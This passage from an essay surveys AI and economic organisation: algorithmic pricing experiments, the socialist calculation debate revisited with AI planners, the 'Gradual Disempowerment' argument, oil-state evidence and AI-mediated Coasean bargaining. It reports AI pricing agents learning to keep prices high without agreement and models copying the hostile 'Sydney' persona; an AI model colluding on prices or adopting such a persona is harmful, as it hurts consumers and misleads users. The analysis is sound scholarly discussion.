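The best evidence that pricing software raises prices outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations. According to Lee, Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. We would expect this if the programs were responding to each other, though we can't tell from margins alone how they did it. The stations used older pricing software, not language models. Firms are now starting to use language models for pricing too, and Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

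Real markets also have features that the experiments leave out. High prices attract new firms, and Garra's result with a third seller suggests that even one more firm can make a big difference. Customers shop around, costs change, and managers can overrule the software. Automated pricing also doesn't usually lead to collusion. When Bichler and colleagues ran standard learning programs against each other in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, most of the programs ended up close to the competitive price.

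The figures from these experiments therefore shouldn't be applied to whole economies. A tipping point of 2 per cent or a price of $1.79 depends on a particular model, and often on the wording of its instructions. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, especially where a few sellers can see each other's prices, change their own often, and have software that aims at long-run profit. Such a market would be hard to police, because antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and an investigator who searched the sellers' records might find only that each had told its agent to make money.

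## Could a sufficiently intelligent planner replace the market?

If sellers' AI agents can keep prices high without any agreement, a government might prefer to set prices itself, or even let one very capable AI decide what the whole economy should make. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any planner could give people at least as much of what they want as a market does, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate.

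### From Mises to Lange and back to Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that a socialist state could have a market for consumer goods. If it gave everyone tobacco coupons, people would swap cigars for cigarettes, and officials could see from the rate of exchange which they valued more. But the state would own all the steel, coal and machines, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices.

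Mises's example is a new railway. Say it would take 50,000 tonnes of steel and four million hours of work to build, and would save 20,000 tonnes of coal a year. Nobody can subtract tonnes of coal from hours of work. In a market economy, an accountant multiplies each quantity by its price and sees whether the savings exceed the costs. Officials without prices can still order the railway, but Mises thought they would be "groping in the dark". He made an exception for an economy where nothing changed, because it could keep repeating what had worked.

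The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered him in the 1930s. Earlier economists had shown that the right prices are the solution to a large set of equations, and Hayek and Lionel Robbins had objected that nobody could solve so many in practice. Lange replied that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. Suppose it sets steel at £500 a tonne, and factories ask for 11 million tonnes while the mills offer 9 million. The board raises the price to £700, and the factories ask for 9 million while the mills offer 11 million. At £600, both figures are 10 million, so the board keeps that price.

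In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that he would now answer Hayek and Robbins, "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, and a poor one, because its trial and error caused business cycles. But he admitted that some economic problems were too complex for any computer, and that forecasts of what consumers would buy still had to be confirmed by actual sales in shops.

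Hayek had published his best reply 22 years earlier, in 1945. He wrote that if a planner knew everyone's preferences and all the available means, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". A computer can do logic, but somebody has to put the right numbers into Lange's equations, and Hayek argued that no single mind ever has them.

Lange's argument about computers and Hayek's reply address different obstacles to planning. A planner has to compute a good plan, gather the facts that go into it, get people to reveal facts they would rather hide, and create facts that don't exist yet. Intelligence helps a great deal with computing, somewhat with gathering, and least with the last two.

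### Computing the plan

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented linear programming, a method for getting the most valuable output from limited resources when outputs rise in proportion to inputs. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked how long it would take to plan a whole economy this way. With *n* quantities to choose and *m* limits to respect, the best practical methods need a number of steps proportional to at most

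(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*),

where *ε* is the error the planner will accept. If *m* and *n* grow together, the number of steps grows like *n*^3.5.

In 1983 the Soviet Union made about 12 million different products. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan 12 million quantities in one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk until it gets there, so the plan has to treat coats in each place as a separate good. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years. Setting only the prices and letting firms do the rest wouldn't help, because as far as anyone knew, the best prices were as hard to compute as the best plan.

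This estimate relies on a worst-case formula, and a real economy may be easier to plan. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved a lower worst-case bound, which grows only like *n*^2.37. In theory, that cuts a thousand years to about five months, although their method isn't practical to run.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm, found by its AI, that solves linear programs in strongly polynomial time. This means the guaranteed number of steps depends only on how many quantities and limits the problem has, whereas with older methods it also depends on how many digits the data have. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimization.

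This helps planners less than it helps mathematicians. A bakery knows its capacity only approximately, and precision never accounted for most of the computation. In Shalizi's formula, cutting the acceptable error from a thousandth to a millionth only doubles the number of steps. A strongly polynomial algorithm can also still be very slow with billions of goods. The result matters more as a sign of what AI can do. It solved a problem that researchers had failed to solve for decades, so it would be rash to assume that planning will stay too hard to compute.

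Some of the computing remains hard. Linear programming leaves out fixed costs, such as the pilot's wages on a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which are the same for one passenger as for two hundred. Shalizi points out that there is no general fast method for solving problems with such costs. But markets also handle fixed costs badly, often by producing monopolies, and a planner only has to do better than a real market, not find the best possible plan.

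Some socialists think the computation needed for planning was never hard. In 1990 the computer scientist Paul Cockshott described a fast way to work out which resources a given list of outputs requires. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replies that this only totals the resources for a plan someone has already chosen. Suppose one way of making a coat takes three hours of work and one unit of electricity, while another takes one hour and ten units. Neither uses less of both, so the planner can't choose between them without knowing what work and electricity are worth elsewhere. Mises's railway example illustrates the same problem. Linear programming can calculate such values, but only from complete figures about the rest of the economy.

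*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists another recent advance, a fast algorithm for certain two-player games in which both players can see the whole position. An economy, by contrast, has millions of players, and most of its state is hidden.

### Gathering the facts

*Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post about Soviet planning, mentions a researcher who complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent modelling. Hayek thought that even clean data would leave out what matters, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. A ministry may know that a region has 10,000 tonnes of tomatoes, but not that half will be soft by Friday. Hayek concluded that the planner would have to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot".

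This part of Hayek's argument is weaker than it used to be. Ministries needed categories partly because no office could read a million letters. An AI can, so a foreman can write that the left-hand press jams on damp days. Shops already record most of their sales electronically, and cameras can tell soft tomatoes from firm ones. An AI agent could also replace the man on the spot and report everything it saw to the planner.

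But intelligence can't replace an observation that nobody has made, just as it couldn't replace the unseen cards in Han's puzzle. A foreman may also know by feel when the press is about to jam without being able to explain how. Sensors and cameras could capture some of this knowledge, but someone has to install them where they are needed, and local people often know best where that is.

A planner also needs to know what people want. If there is cloth for either more towels or more nappies, it has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth, and make similar judgements about millions of other goods. Shalizi doubts that any person could do this. He thinks voters could choose only between rough summaries of plans, leaving officials to fill in the details according to their own values. An AI that had talked with every household would make better guesses than a ministry. But many people don't know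 how much they want something until they have to give up something else for it.

### Lies, and facts that don't exist yet

Suppose a factory manager can make 100 tonnes a month. If he tells the planner so, 100 tonnes will become his target, and he will miss it whenever a machine breaks. If he reports 80 instead, he can meet his target easily. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners.

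Rewarding managers for measured output creates another problem. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, notes that a manager judged on quantity does better by making ten million defective products than 9,999,999 excellent ones. But the review says the novel presents this as less damaging than the Soviet failure to send goods where people could use them.

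A more intelligent planner would catch more lies, for example by comparing a factory's reports with its electricity use. But the manager might have an AI too, which could help him lie better. Rewarding honesty may work better. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. This works only if they bid with something they could have spent elsewhere, though, so a planner who uses such auctions has brought back prices.

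Other facts don't exist until people act. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order*, Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke argue that AI planners couldn't collect prices as they might collect facts about the physical world. Prices arise when people bid for scarce resources, and entrepreneurs keep changing them by testing ideas about what people will want. In FEE's *The Wisdom of the Market* (2026), Boettke adds that AI has only past data to draw on, and that no algorithm twenty years ago could have predicted the market for social media influencers.

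AI can come up with ideas that weren't in anyone's data, such as the new algorithm for linear programming, so the claim about looking backward is weak. But it can't find out by thinking alone whether people will like a new product enough to give up something else for it. An entrepreneur finds out by offering the product for sale, and loses money if she was wrong.

A planner could also run trials. To learn as much from them as people do in a market, it would have to let customers refuse its products, close projects that failed, and let people with odd ideas use resources without first convincing it. The more of this it did, the more its economy would resemble a market.

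### When everyone else has AI too

Alex Tabarrok, who writes Marginal Revolution with Cowen, argues there that it is a mistake to assume only the planner will gain much from AI. Firms and individuals will also use AIs to make their own decisions, and each AI will have to take account of what the others decide. The economy therefore becomes more complex as AIs improve, so greater computing power doesn't make it any easier to organise perfectly.

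If ten firms each have ten options, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible combinations. If better AI lets each firm consider a hundred options, there are 10²⁰, ten billion times as many. A planner trying to compare them all would fall further behind even if its computers became a hundred times faster in the meantime.

The number of combinations exaggerates the difficulty, because a planner rarely has to check them all. If the ten firms don't affect one another, it can check each firm's ten options separately, which makes only a hundred checks. Linear programming also finds the best plan without trying every combination. The problem is hard when the best choice for one firm depends on what several others do, which is common among competitors but much less common between, say, a bakery and a shipyard.

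Tabarrok's argument also assumes that the AIs will be hard for one another to predict. If all ten firms use the same model and get the same advice, only ten combinations are possible, and a planner with its own copy of the model can predict which one they will choose. In Lee's pricing experiment, the Gemini sellers were this predictable at the start, but the GPT sellers weren't. The planner's copy is also reliable only if it gets the same information as the firm's model. A firm that lost money by being predictable could also tell its model to choose partly at random.

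Computing power also doesn't have to grow evenly. Tabarrok thinks no AI will get far enough ahead of the others to take all their decisions into account. But a government or company with a thousand times as much computing power as everybody else combined could simulate each rival's AI many times over before acting. It would still lack its rivals' private information, and if it got its lead by keeping computers away from everyone else, it would also lose whatever other people might have discovered with those computers.

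Tabarrok's argument is also weaker against full central planning, because a planner who replaces the market gives firms orders and doesn't have to predict what independent firms will do. The argument is strongest against a government that wants to steer an economy full of independent AI agents. Under full planning, people would still choose what to buy and how hard to work, but they already make those choices today.

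### The same information for everyone

In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu drew on Hayek to argue that even a very powerful language model couldn't capture dispersed knowledge, because much of it can't be turned into statistics. He was more worried that AI would stop markets from using that knowledge. A few large companies were developing the technology and gathering information in one place, and he could easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model.

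Suppose a hundred grain traders each watch the weather in a different district. The price of wheat then reflects a hundred sets of observations. If the traders all rely on one model's forecast instead, the price mostly reflects that forecast. The market has then lost much of what Hayek valued in it, its use of knowledge scattered among many people, even though nobody has imposed a plan.

This outcome isn't inevitable. A trader can profit from noticing hail that the model has missed, so she has a reason to keep looking. The traders could also tell the model what they see, which would spread their knowledge faster than prices do. When Acemoglu wrote, he thought Google and Microsoft dominated the field, whereas companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek now offer competing models. But competition helps only if the companies' models make different mistakes. Acemoglu concludes that keeping information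 decentralised may require regulation, which many of Hayek's followers would resist.

He also warns against treating bad planning as a failure of calculation. Stalin had all the information he needed to seize Ukraine's grain during the famine of the early 1930s. The knowledge problem hinders a ruler much less if he doesn't care what anyone else wants, and better computers would make his work easier.

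### Planned islands

Planning already works on a large scale inside firms. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars looking at Earth through a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market trades as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green over both the United States and the Soviet Union, because most people are employees whose bosses tell them what to do.

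In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained that firms exist to avoid the transaction costs of using a market, which are the costs of finding a partner, striking a bargain and enforcing it. A newspaper could hire a different editor every morning, but keeping one on staff is cheaper. If planning works so well inside firms, though, we need to explain why one giant firm doesn't run everything.

A firm has an easier task than a national planner. Shalizi thinks planning works when the planners have good data, a limited problem and a clear goal, and that larger problems will become manageable as computing power grows. A towel maker doesn't have to decide what towels are worth to society, because it can see which product makes more money. But even a firm can struggle to gather the facts it needs. When demand fell in 1924, General Motors discovered that it had no reliable figures for how many of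 its cars customers were buying. Its president, Alfred Sloan, had dealers send in reports and paid an outside company for data on new registrations.

Firms also rely on prices set in outside markets. Mises pointed out that a company can judge its departments only because labour and materials have market prices. For example, a carmaker that makes gearboxes for £900 each knows it is wasting money if other suppliers sell equally good ones for £800. Mises's follower Murray Rothbard inferred that this limits the size of firms. If the carmaker bought every gearbox maker, steel mill and mine, it would have no outside prices to compare its costs with.

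Rothbard's limit still leaves room for some very large firms, and AI could make them larger or smaller. It makes planning easier, so a firm could manage more by itself. But it also makes buying from outsiders cheaper, because AI agents can search and negotiate for almost nothing, which lowers transaction costs.

Planned economies have relied on outside prices. From the late 1950s, the Soviet Union and its allies based the prices of goods they traded with one another on averages of world market prices. A planner in charge of the whole world economy would have no outside prices to copy. It could let its own departments trade among themselves, but Mises thought this would produce real prices only if the departments owned what they traded.

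AI may weaken that objection. A human manager who risks only the state's money may bargain carelessly, but a planner could give millions of AI agents separate budgets and train each agent to protect its budget as an owner would. Their trades might produce useful prices without private ownership, although nobody has tried this with a whole economy. The planner would also give up control of those prices, and its agents might learn to keep them high, as the sellers in the pricing experiments did.

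## Does AI change how societies work, or only strengthen what is already there?

Mises and Lange disagreed about who should run an economy, but both assumed that people would do most of the work and buy most of what it produced. AI could make that assumption false, though researchers disagree about whether it will and how much would change if it did. Some see AI as the latest in a long series of technologies that have reorganised society. Others think it could remove the main reason economies and governments have served people as well as they have.

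### A technology like markets and bureaucracies

One argument for continuity comes from *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare these models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents. A price condenses scattered knowledge into one number, as in Hayek's tin example, and a census reduces a population to a few categories. Both are usable because they leave out most of the detail. A language model condenses an enormous body of text in a similar way. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly using what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

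If this is right, history is a good guide to what AI will do. Markets and bureaucracies also made some people rich, put others out of work and raised fears that everyone would become alike. Societies limited the damage by adding further institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. Farrell and colleagues stress that people had to work hard to get these.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, say that the "Singularity", the moment when technology is supposed to transform human life completely, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. People have long lived among vast, impersonal systems. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners mixed just enough good grain into the bad to sell all of it at the higher grade. Farmers felt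 cheated, but the system looked so technical that they struggled to organise against it.

Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will give rulers a perfectly obedient state. Chinese officials whose superiors judge them on economic growth have learned to manipulate the figures, and they could learn to slant the documents that an AI reads. A government that punishes open dissent also has few records of what dissent looks like before it breaks out, so its AI has little to learn from.

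The claim about agents is the weakest part of this case. In early 2025 Farrell and colleagues thought AI systems were still very far from being able to learn about a changing world and set themselves new goals, as people do. AI agents have improved a great deal since then. Farrell and colleagues also say that markets and bureaucracies work only because people have these abilities, so if AI acquires them too, the history of earlier social technologies becomes a much less reliable guide to AI's effects.

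### Will slow adoption keep AI normal?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a different case for continuity, which depends less on what AI can do. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to matter a great deal. But they think its effects will take decades, because companies must turn models into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. They expect people to stay in control, and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI.

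A later guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology distinguishes between having access to a technology and using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. Institutions can be even slower to change. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone.

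*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer from AI's gradual impacts that it is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because farming took thousands of years to spread and still ended foraging almost everywhere. Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, but it doesn't determine how much society eventually changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a limit to their view. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* says both sides agree that things would not be normal if, within a decade, companies developed and deployed AI that could do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They disagree about whether this will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor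 think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks this is far too slow. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that this will make most claims about what it can't do irrelevant. In November 2026 the group shortened its forecasts again. The update's unanimous forecast is that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

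The two sides shared one prediction that has already failed, at least in mathematics. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but it has since found the new algorithm for linear programming, among other results. Narayanan and Kapoor say a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they predict slow adoption, not slow invention. Their position is consistent, but they also admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

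### Strange descendants

Robin Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. In a 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he assumes that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy, and that this rate will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours whether or not anyone builds advanced AI, and we may live long enough to come into conflict with them.

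Hanson thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had seen them coming. About fifty years before he wrote, the public formed a vivid picture of a future with nuclear energy and in effect rejected it. Language models have now given people a similar picture of a future full of AI, and he worries that the public will stop that future too.

*AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, argues that AIs will be our descendants, not rival aliens. In its view, we are giving them our art, law, humour and love of liberty, and they will pass these on to the AIs they help to build. The article argues that evolution gave us a fear of powerful strangers, and that we are wrong to turn it on our own offspring.

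Hanson is right that values change without AI too. A medieval bishop would probably be horrified by modern Europe. But whatever our great-grandchildren believe, they will need food, clean air and somewhere to sleep, so any society they run will have to provide these things, while a society run by AIs would not. Hanson hopes only that people might retire and live off their investments, and he says this is far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years does now.

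### Why have institutions served people at all?

The strongest case for a break concerns this kind of need. It comes from the paper that Cowen was answering, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy.
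3. They also do so because they need people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. This is easy to overlook, since no society has ever managed without them.
4. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, the need shrinks, and people's deliberate influence shrinks with it.
5. Some institutions already profit from harming people, and AI will help them do it more effectively.
6. Money buys political influence, and political influence shapes the economy and culture, so people who lose power in one of these areas will find it harder to keep it in the others.

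They conclude that people could eventually lose the ability to affect what happens to them, and perhaps even to feed themselves. None of the steps requires an AI to disobey its owner or plot with other AIs.

Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of what the country produces. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose a great deal of economic influence without becoming poorer. If the economy grew twentyfold while people's share of spending fell from 70 per cent to 7, they would spend twice as much as before. But if the price of land rose as fast as the economy, that money would buy only a tenth as much land as before.

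States built schools when they needed skilled workers and extended the vote when they needed willing soldiers. Rulers also have to worry that police and soldiers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd, a worry that automated forces would remove.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. An idea that AIs can pass to one another doesn't need human followers to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, and these went into the training data of later models, including other companies' models. Some of these models now adopt the same character with little prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly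 because models could easily reproduce it.

Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on the state instead of employers, while the state would no longer depend on them.

### The same strike in two states

An example with invented numbers shows why a state's source of income might matter so much. Suppose one state gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, while another gets 5 per cent from those taxes and nearly all the rest from AI companies. In both, workers go on strike for a year.

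| | State that taxes wages | State that taxes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers strike | 7% | 0.5% |
| Revenue lost if all workers strike | 70% | 5% |

Suppose the strikers want something that would cost 2 per cent of revenue. The first state saves money by agreeing as soon as a tenth of its workers walk out, while the second saves money by waiting. Even if all its workers stopped work, the second state would lose less than the first loses from a tenth.

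The comparison covers only the government's money. If the second state holds fair elections, the strikers can still vote the government out. But a government that can ignore strikes has less to lose by making elections less fair.

### What oil states show

Some governments already depend mainly on revenue that few of their citizens help to produce. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these "rentier states" should be less democratic than others.

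Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this question using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He measured each state's reliance on oil as the value of its fuel exports divided by its national income, which was about 46 per cent for Kuwait, 34 per cent for Saudi Arabia and 13 per cent for Norway. Most of the countries that rely heavily on oil are in the Middle East, so he allowed for other possible causes, such as Islam and the region's history. He concluded that oil makes states less democratic, and that other minerals do too.

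Ross considered three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax people lightly and buy support, so fewer people demand a say. They can also spend more on their security forces. And growth based on oil may not produce the education and new kinds of work that tend to lead to democracy. The first is closest to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but it is disputed. The political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, although heavy taxes had often led to revolts.

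A comparison between countries can mislead if oil states already differed from the others before they found oil. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time in a 2011 study, using data on 168 countries from as far back as 1800. They found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some tests pointed slightly the other way. Latin America fits their result better than Ross's. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning showed that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

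In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's analysis and argued that two centuries is too long to treat as one period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. In Haber and Menaldo's own data, oil is associated with less democracy after that change but not before it.

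Natural disasters provide another test, because a disaster in one oil-producing country raises the price that all the others receive, for reasons unrelated to their own politics. Between 1968 and 2002, the extra income made those countries less democratic, by considerably more than simple comparisons between countries suggest.

On balance, the evidence supports the claim that, at least since the 1970s, governments have become less accountable when they get their money without their citizens' help. It also suggests that the effect of AI will depend on who collects the profits. A state that owned the AI would resemble Saudi Arabia. A state that taxed a few large private companies would still depend on those companies for money, so it would have more reason to please them than the voters.

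Oil states are an imperfect comparison in two ways. First, most were not democracies when the money arrived, so they are better evidence that oil helps dictators survive than that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Second, oil states still need people, which makes AI look more worrying. The shah of Iran had plenty of oil money, but he still depended on oil workers and the army. Strikes by the workers stopped most of the country's oil production in late 1978, and the army finished off his government by declaring itself neutral in February 1979.

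### Does Cowen's reply meet the argument?

On Marginal Revolution, Cowen gave several reasons for doubt besides questioning whether humans were ever in control. People were already copying the Chinese company DeepSeek's models very cheaply, so he expected AI to be decentralised, with "plenty of human ownership". He also pointed out that one person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, with or without AI, but societies hardly ever unite against anyone except serious criminals. He saw no reason to think that AIs in China and America would collude against humans, so he thought "checks and balances forever" was much more likely.

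His question about control has a good deal of truth in it, but it doesn't count against Kulveit and colleagues. They claim that institutions have mostly given people what they want, which can happen without anyone being in control. In Brian Barry's terms, people may have been lucky, because they got what they wanted without having to fight for it. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this luck to institutions' need for people, and they warn that it may end. If people have never been able to steer their societies, there is more reason to worry, because they would have no other protection.

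Cowen's point about collusion also doesn't rebut Kulveit and colleagues, who assume there is none. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in about 1915, and about 3 million by 1960. This happened without collusion, as carmakers competed fiercely and farmers and hauliers switched to something cheaper. Competition protects a lone worker because an employer who treats him badly may lose him to another, but this helps only as long as some employer wants him.

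A much better reply is that people, unlike horses, own things. If shares in AI companies were widely held, dividends could replace wages, and firms would still make what people wanted to buy. People can also vote. Rich countries treat their pensioners fairly well, although most pensioners no longer work, and this is perhaps the best evidence that people don't have to be useful to be safe.

But pensioners live in societies that depend on their children, and nearly everyone who votes for a pension hopes to draw one. It is harder to say what would happen if nobody of any age were needed. Ownership depends on courts and governments to enforce it, so Cowen's reply works only if states go on protecting people whose work, taxes and military service they could do without. Evidence from oil states suggests that such protection is less likely where the state collects the money itself, though Norway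 shows it is possible.

### Would the owners stop?

Another objection is that somebody would surely notice. Suppose AI systems are honest and do what their owners want. A company's owner could ask her AI adviser where automation was leading. If it told her that people like her would eventually lose their influence, she could stop automating.

Kulveit and colleagues answer with much the same mechanism as Dafoe's, in which those who resist lose out to those who don't. Say a haulage firm makes a profit of 4 per cent on its sales, and keeping human managers costs it 6 per cent of sales more than its rivals spend. If the owner asks whether to replace them, an honest adviser would tell her that if she doesn't, she will go bankrupt and other firms will carry the goods without human managers anyway. So she replaces them. Like the drivers in Braess's paradox, every owner can follow good advice and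 help bring about a result none of them wants.

This answer is weaker where there is less competition. A haulage firm with no close rivals could afford to keep its managers, and a town doesn't go bankrupt because it keeps human teachers. The pressure is probably strongest in finance, software and war, where a small advantage can be decisive. Even there, a law that bound every firm would let the owner keep her managers, just as the Montreal Protocol let chemical companies give up CFCs without losing business to their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to lobby against such laws, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Many owners also wouldn't want to stop automating, because they would be among the last to lose anything.

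### What stays the same

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on social forces that already exist. Firms adopt cheaper methods, money buys political influence, and some customs spread even though they harm people. Competition has also helped people a lot in the past, as when firms that were short of workers raised wages and states that feared their neighbours taught their citizens to read. AI would change how much firms and states need people, and that need could shrink a lot even before machines can do everything.

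Suppose a town has 1,000 builders, and each house takes one builder a year. If machines take over half the work, the same builders can put up 2,000 houses a year, and their pay may well rise. If machines take over 99 per cent of the work, the builders could put up 100,000 houses. But if there is land for only 10,000, the town needs just 100 builders. The other 900 will compete for those jobs and drive the pay down, even though every house still needs some human work.

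In the past, the other 900 would have found different work, but they couldn't if AI did that work too. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages in the next few years would fit both their view and Narayanan and Kapoor's. The long history of automation making workers better off also fits both views, because there was always plenty of other work that only people could do.

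## Could AI give people control that they never had?

AI could also give some people more control than anyone has had before. In *The Choice Transition* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas argue that someone will probably learn to steer history on purpose, perhaps with AI's help. Douglas also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the two arguments are compatible because some people could gain control while others lose it.

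### Forces that couldn't see ahead

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe history as a succession of forces, none of which was directed toward later results such as cities or spacecraft. Physics led to living things, evolution produced brains that could learn from one another, and culture then changed human life much faster than genes could. People can look ahead, but for most of history not very far. For example, they made cheese long before they knew about bacteria.

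To steer history on purpose, a powerful person or coalition would have to foresee new forces, care about distant results, and act together. Anyone who wanted to steer social media in 2004 would have had to predict its effects on politics, care about them twenty years in advance, and get rival companies to hold back. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think humanity has a little of each ability but not nearly enough. AI could improve people's foresight and make agreements easier. It could also make steering harder, if companies run by AI compete so hard that none can pursue anything but growth.

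They think deliberate steering might last because, although every earlier force gave rise to something that overtook it, a government that understood such a threat could block it. This wouldn't require unlimited power or a single ruler. A democracy with well-informed voters might manage it, and so might many groups with different aims, if they could agree to avoid results that none of them wanted.

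One reader replied that most of these forces are forms of Darwinian competition, so permanent steering would mean controlling all competition forever, even among the steerers' own ideas. Steering doesn't require that much control, since a government can let bakeries compete without losing power to them. But the government would have to recognise the dangerous kinds of competition early, and Popper's argument implies that it couldn't foresee the discoveries that might cause them, so it would need to react very quickly or slow research down.

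If some people did gain lasting control over history, most others would never share in it. C. S. Lewis warned in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that if one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later generations would be weaker. Who gains control, and how, therefore matters a great deal.

### A price for diesel fumes

People might gain control by bargaining with one another far more than they can now. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining cost nothing. Usually, though, bargaining takes more time and money than the deal is worth. For example, a delivery driver won't phone forty households before using their street. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposes giving everyone an AI agent that negotiates for them according to their preferences.

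Suppose a detour would cost a delivery firm £2, and the households on a street want £3 between them to put up with the fumes. The truck takes the detour. If they want only £1, the firm pays them and the truck drives through. A family whose child has asthma can ask for much more, and the agents can let a neighbour in labour through for nothing. The households have real control here, because the truck's route depends on how much they mind.

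Krier would settle disputes over building in a similar way. A developer who wants to put up an ugly building would have to offer enough for every nearby homeowner to accept. A single homeowner could then hold out for an absurd sum, so Krier suggests that homeowners form a club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, the software makes the developer a single offer, and every member gets the same amount. He thinks members would then do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating could prevent the deal but wouldn't increase anyone's payment.

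Paying every homeowner the highest figure any of them names doesn't always remove the incentive to exaggerate. Say three homeowners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £40,000. If they are honest, each gets £40,000, and the developer pays £120,000. The first gains nothing by asking for £15,000. But if the developer would pay up to £180,000, any of the three could ask for £60,000 and get it. Krier's other remedy, taxing people on the value they claim, would discourage exaggeration but also charge people who really do love their view.

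The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to cut transaction costs sharply, which could make new kinds of market practical. A job seeker's agent could rank thousands of employers, which she couldn't do herself, and an algorithm could use everyone's rankings to match people with jobs. The agent could also ask about maternity leave under rules that stop the employer from holding the question against her.

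But some transaction costs are useful. Writing a good application takes an evening, so sending one shows an employer that the applicant wants that particular job. When AI can write hundreds of them, employers get too many to read and may choose worse candidates. Sellers may also try to defeat buyers' agents by making prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues therefore leave open whether people would be better off overall.

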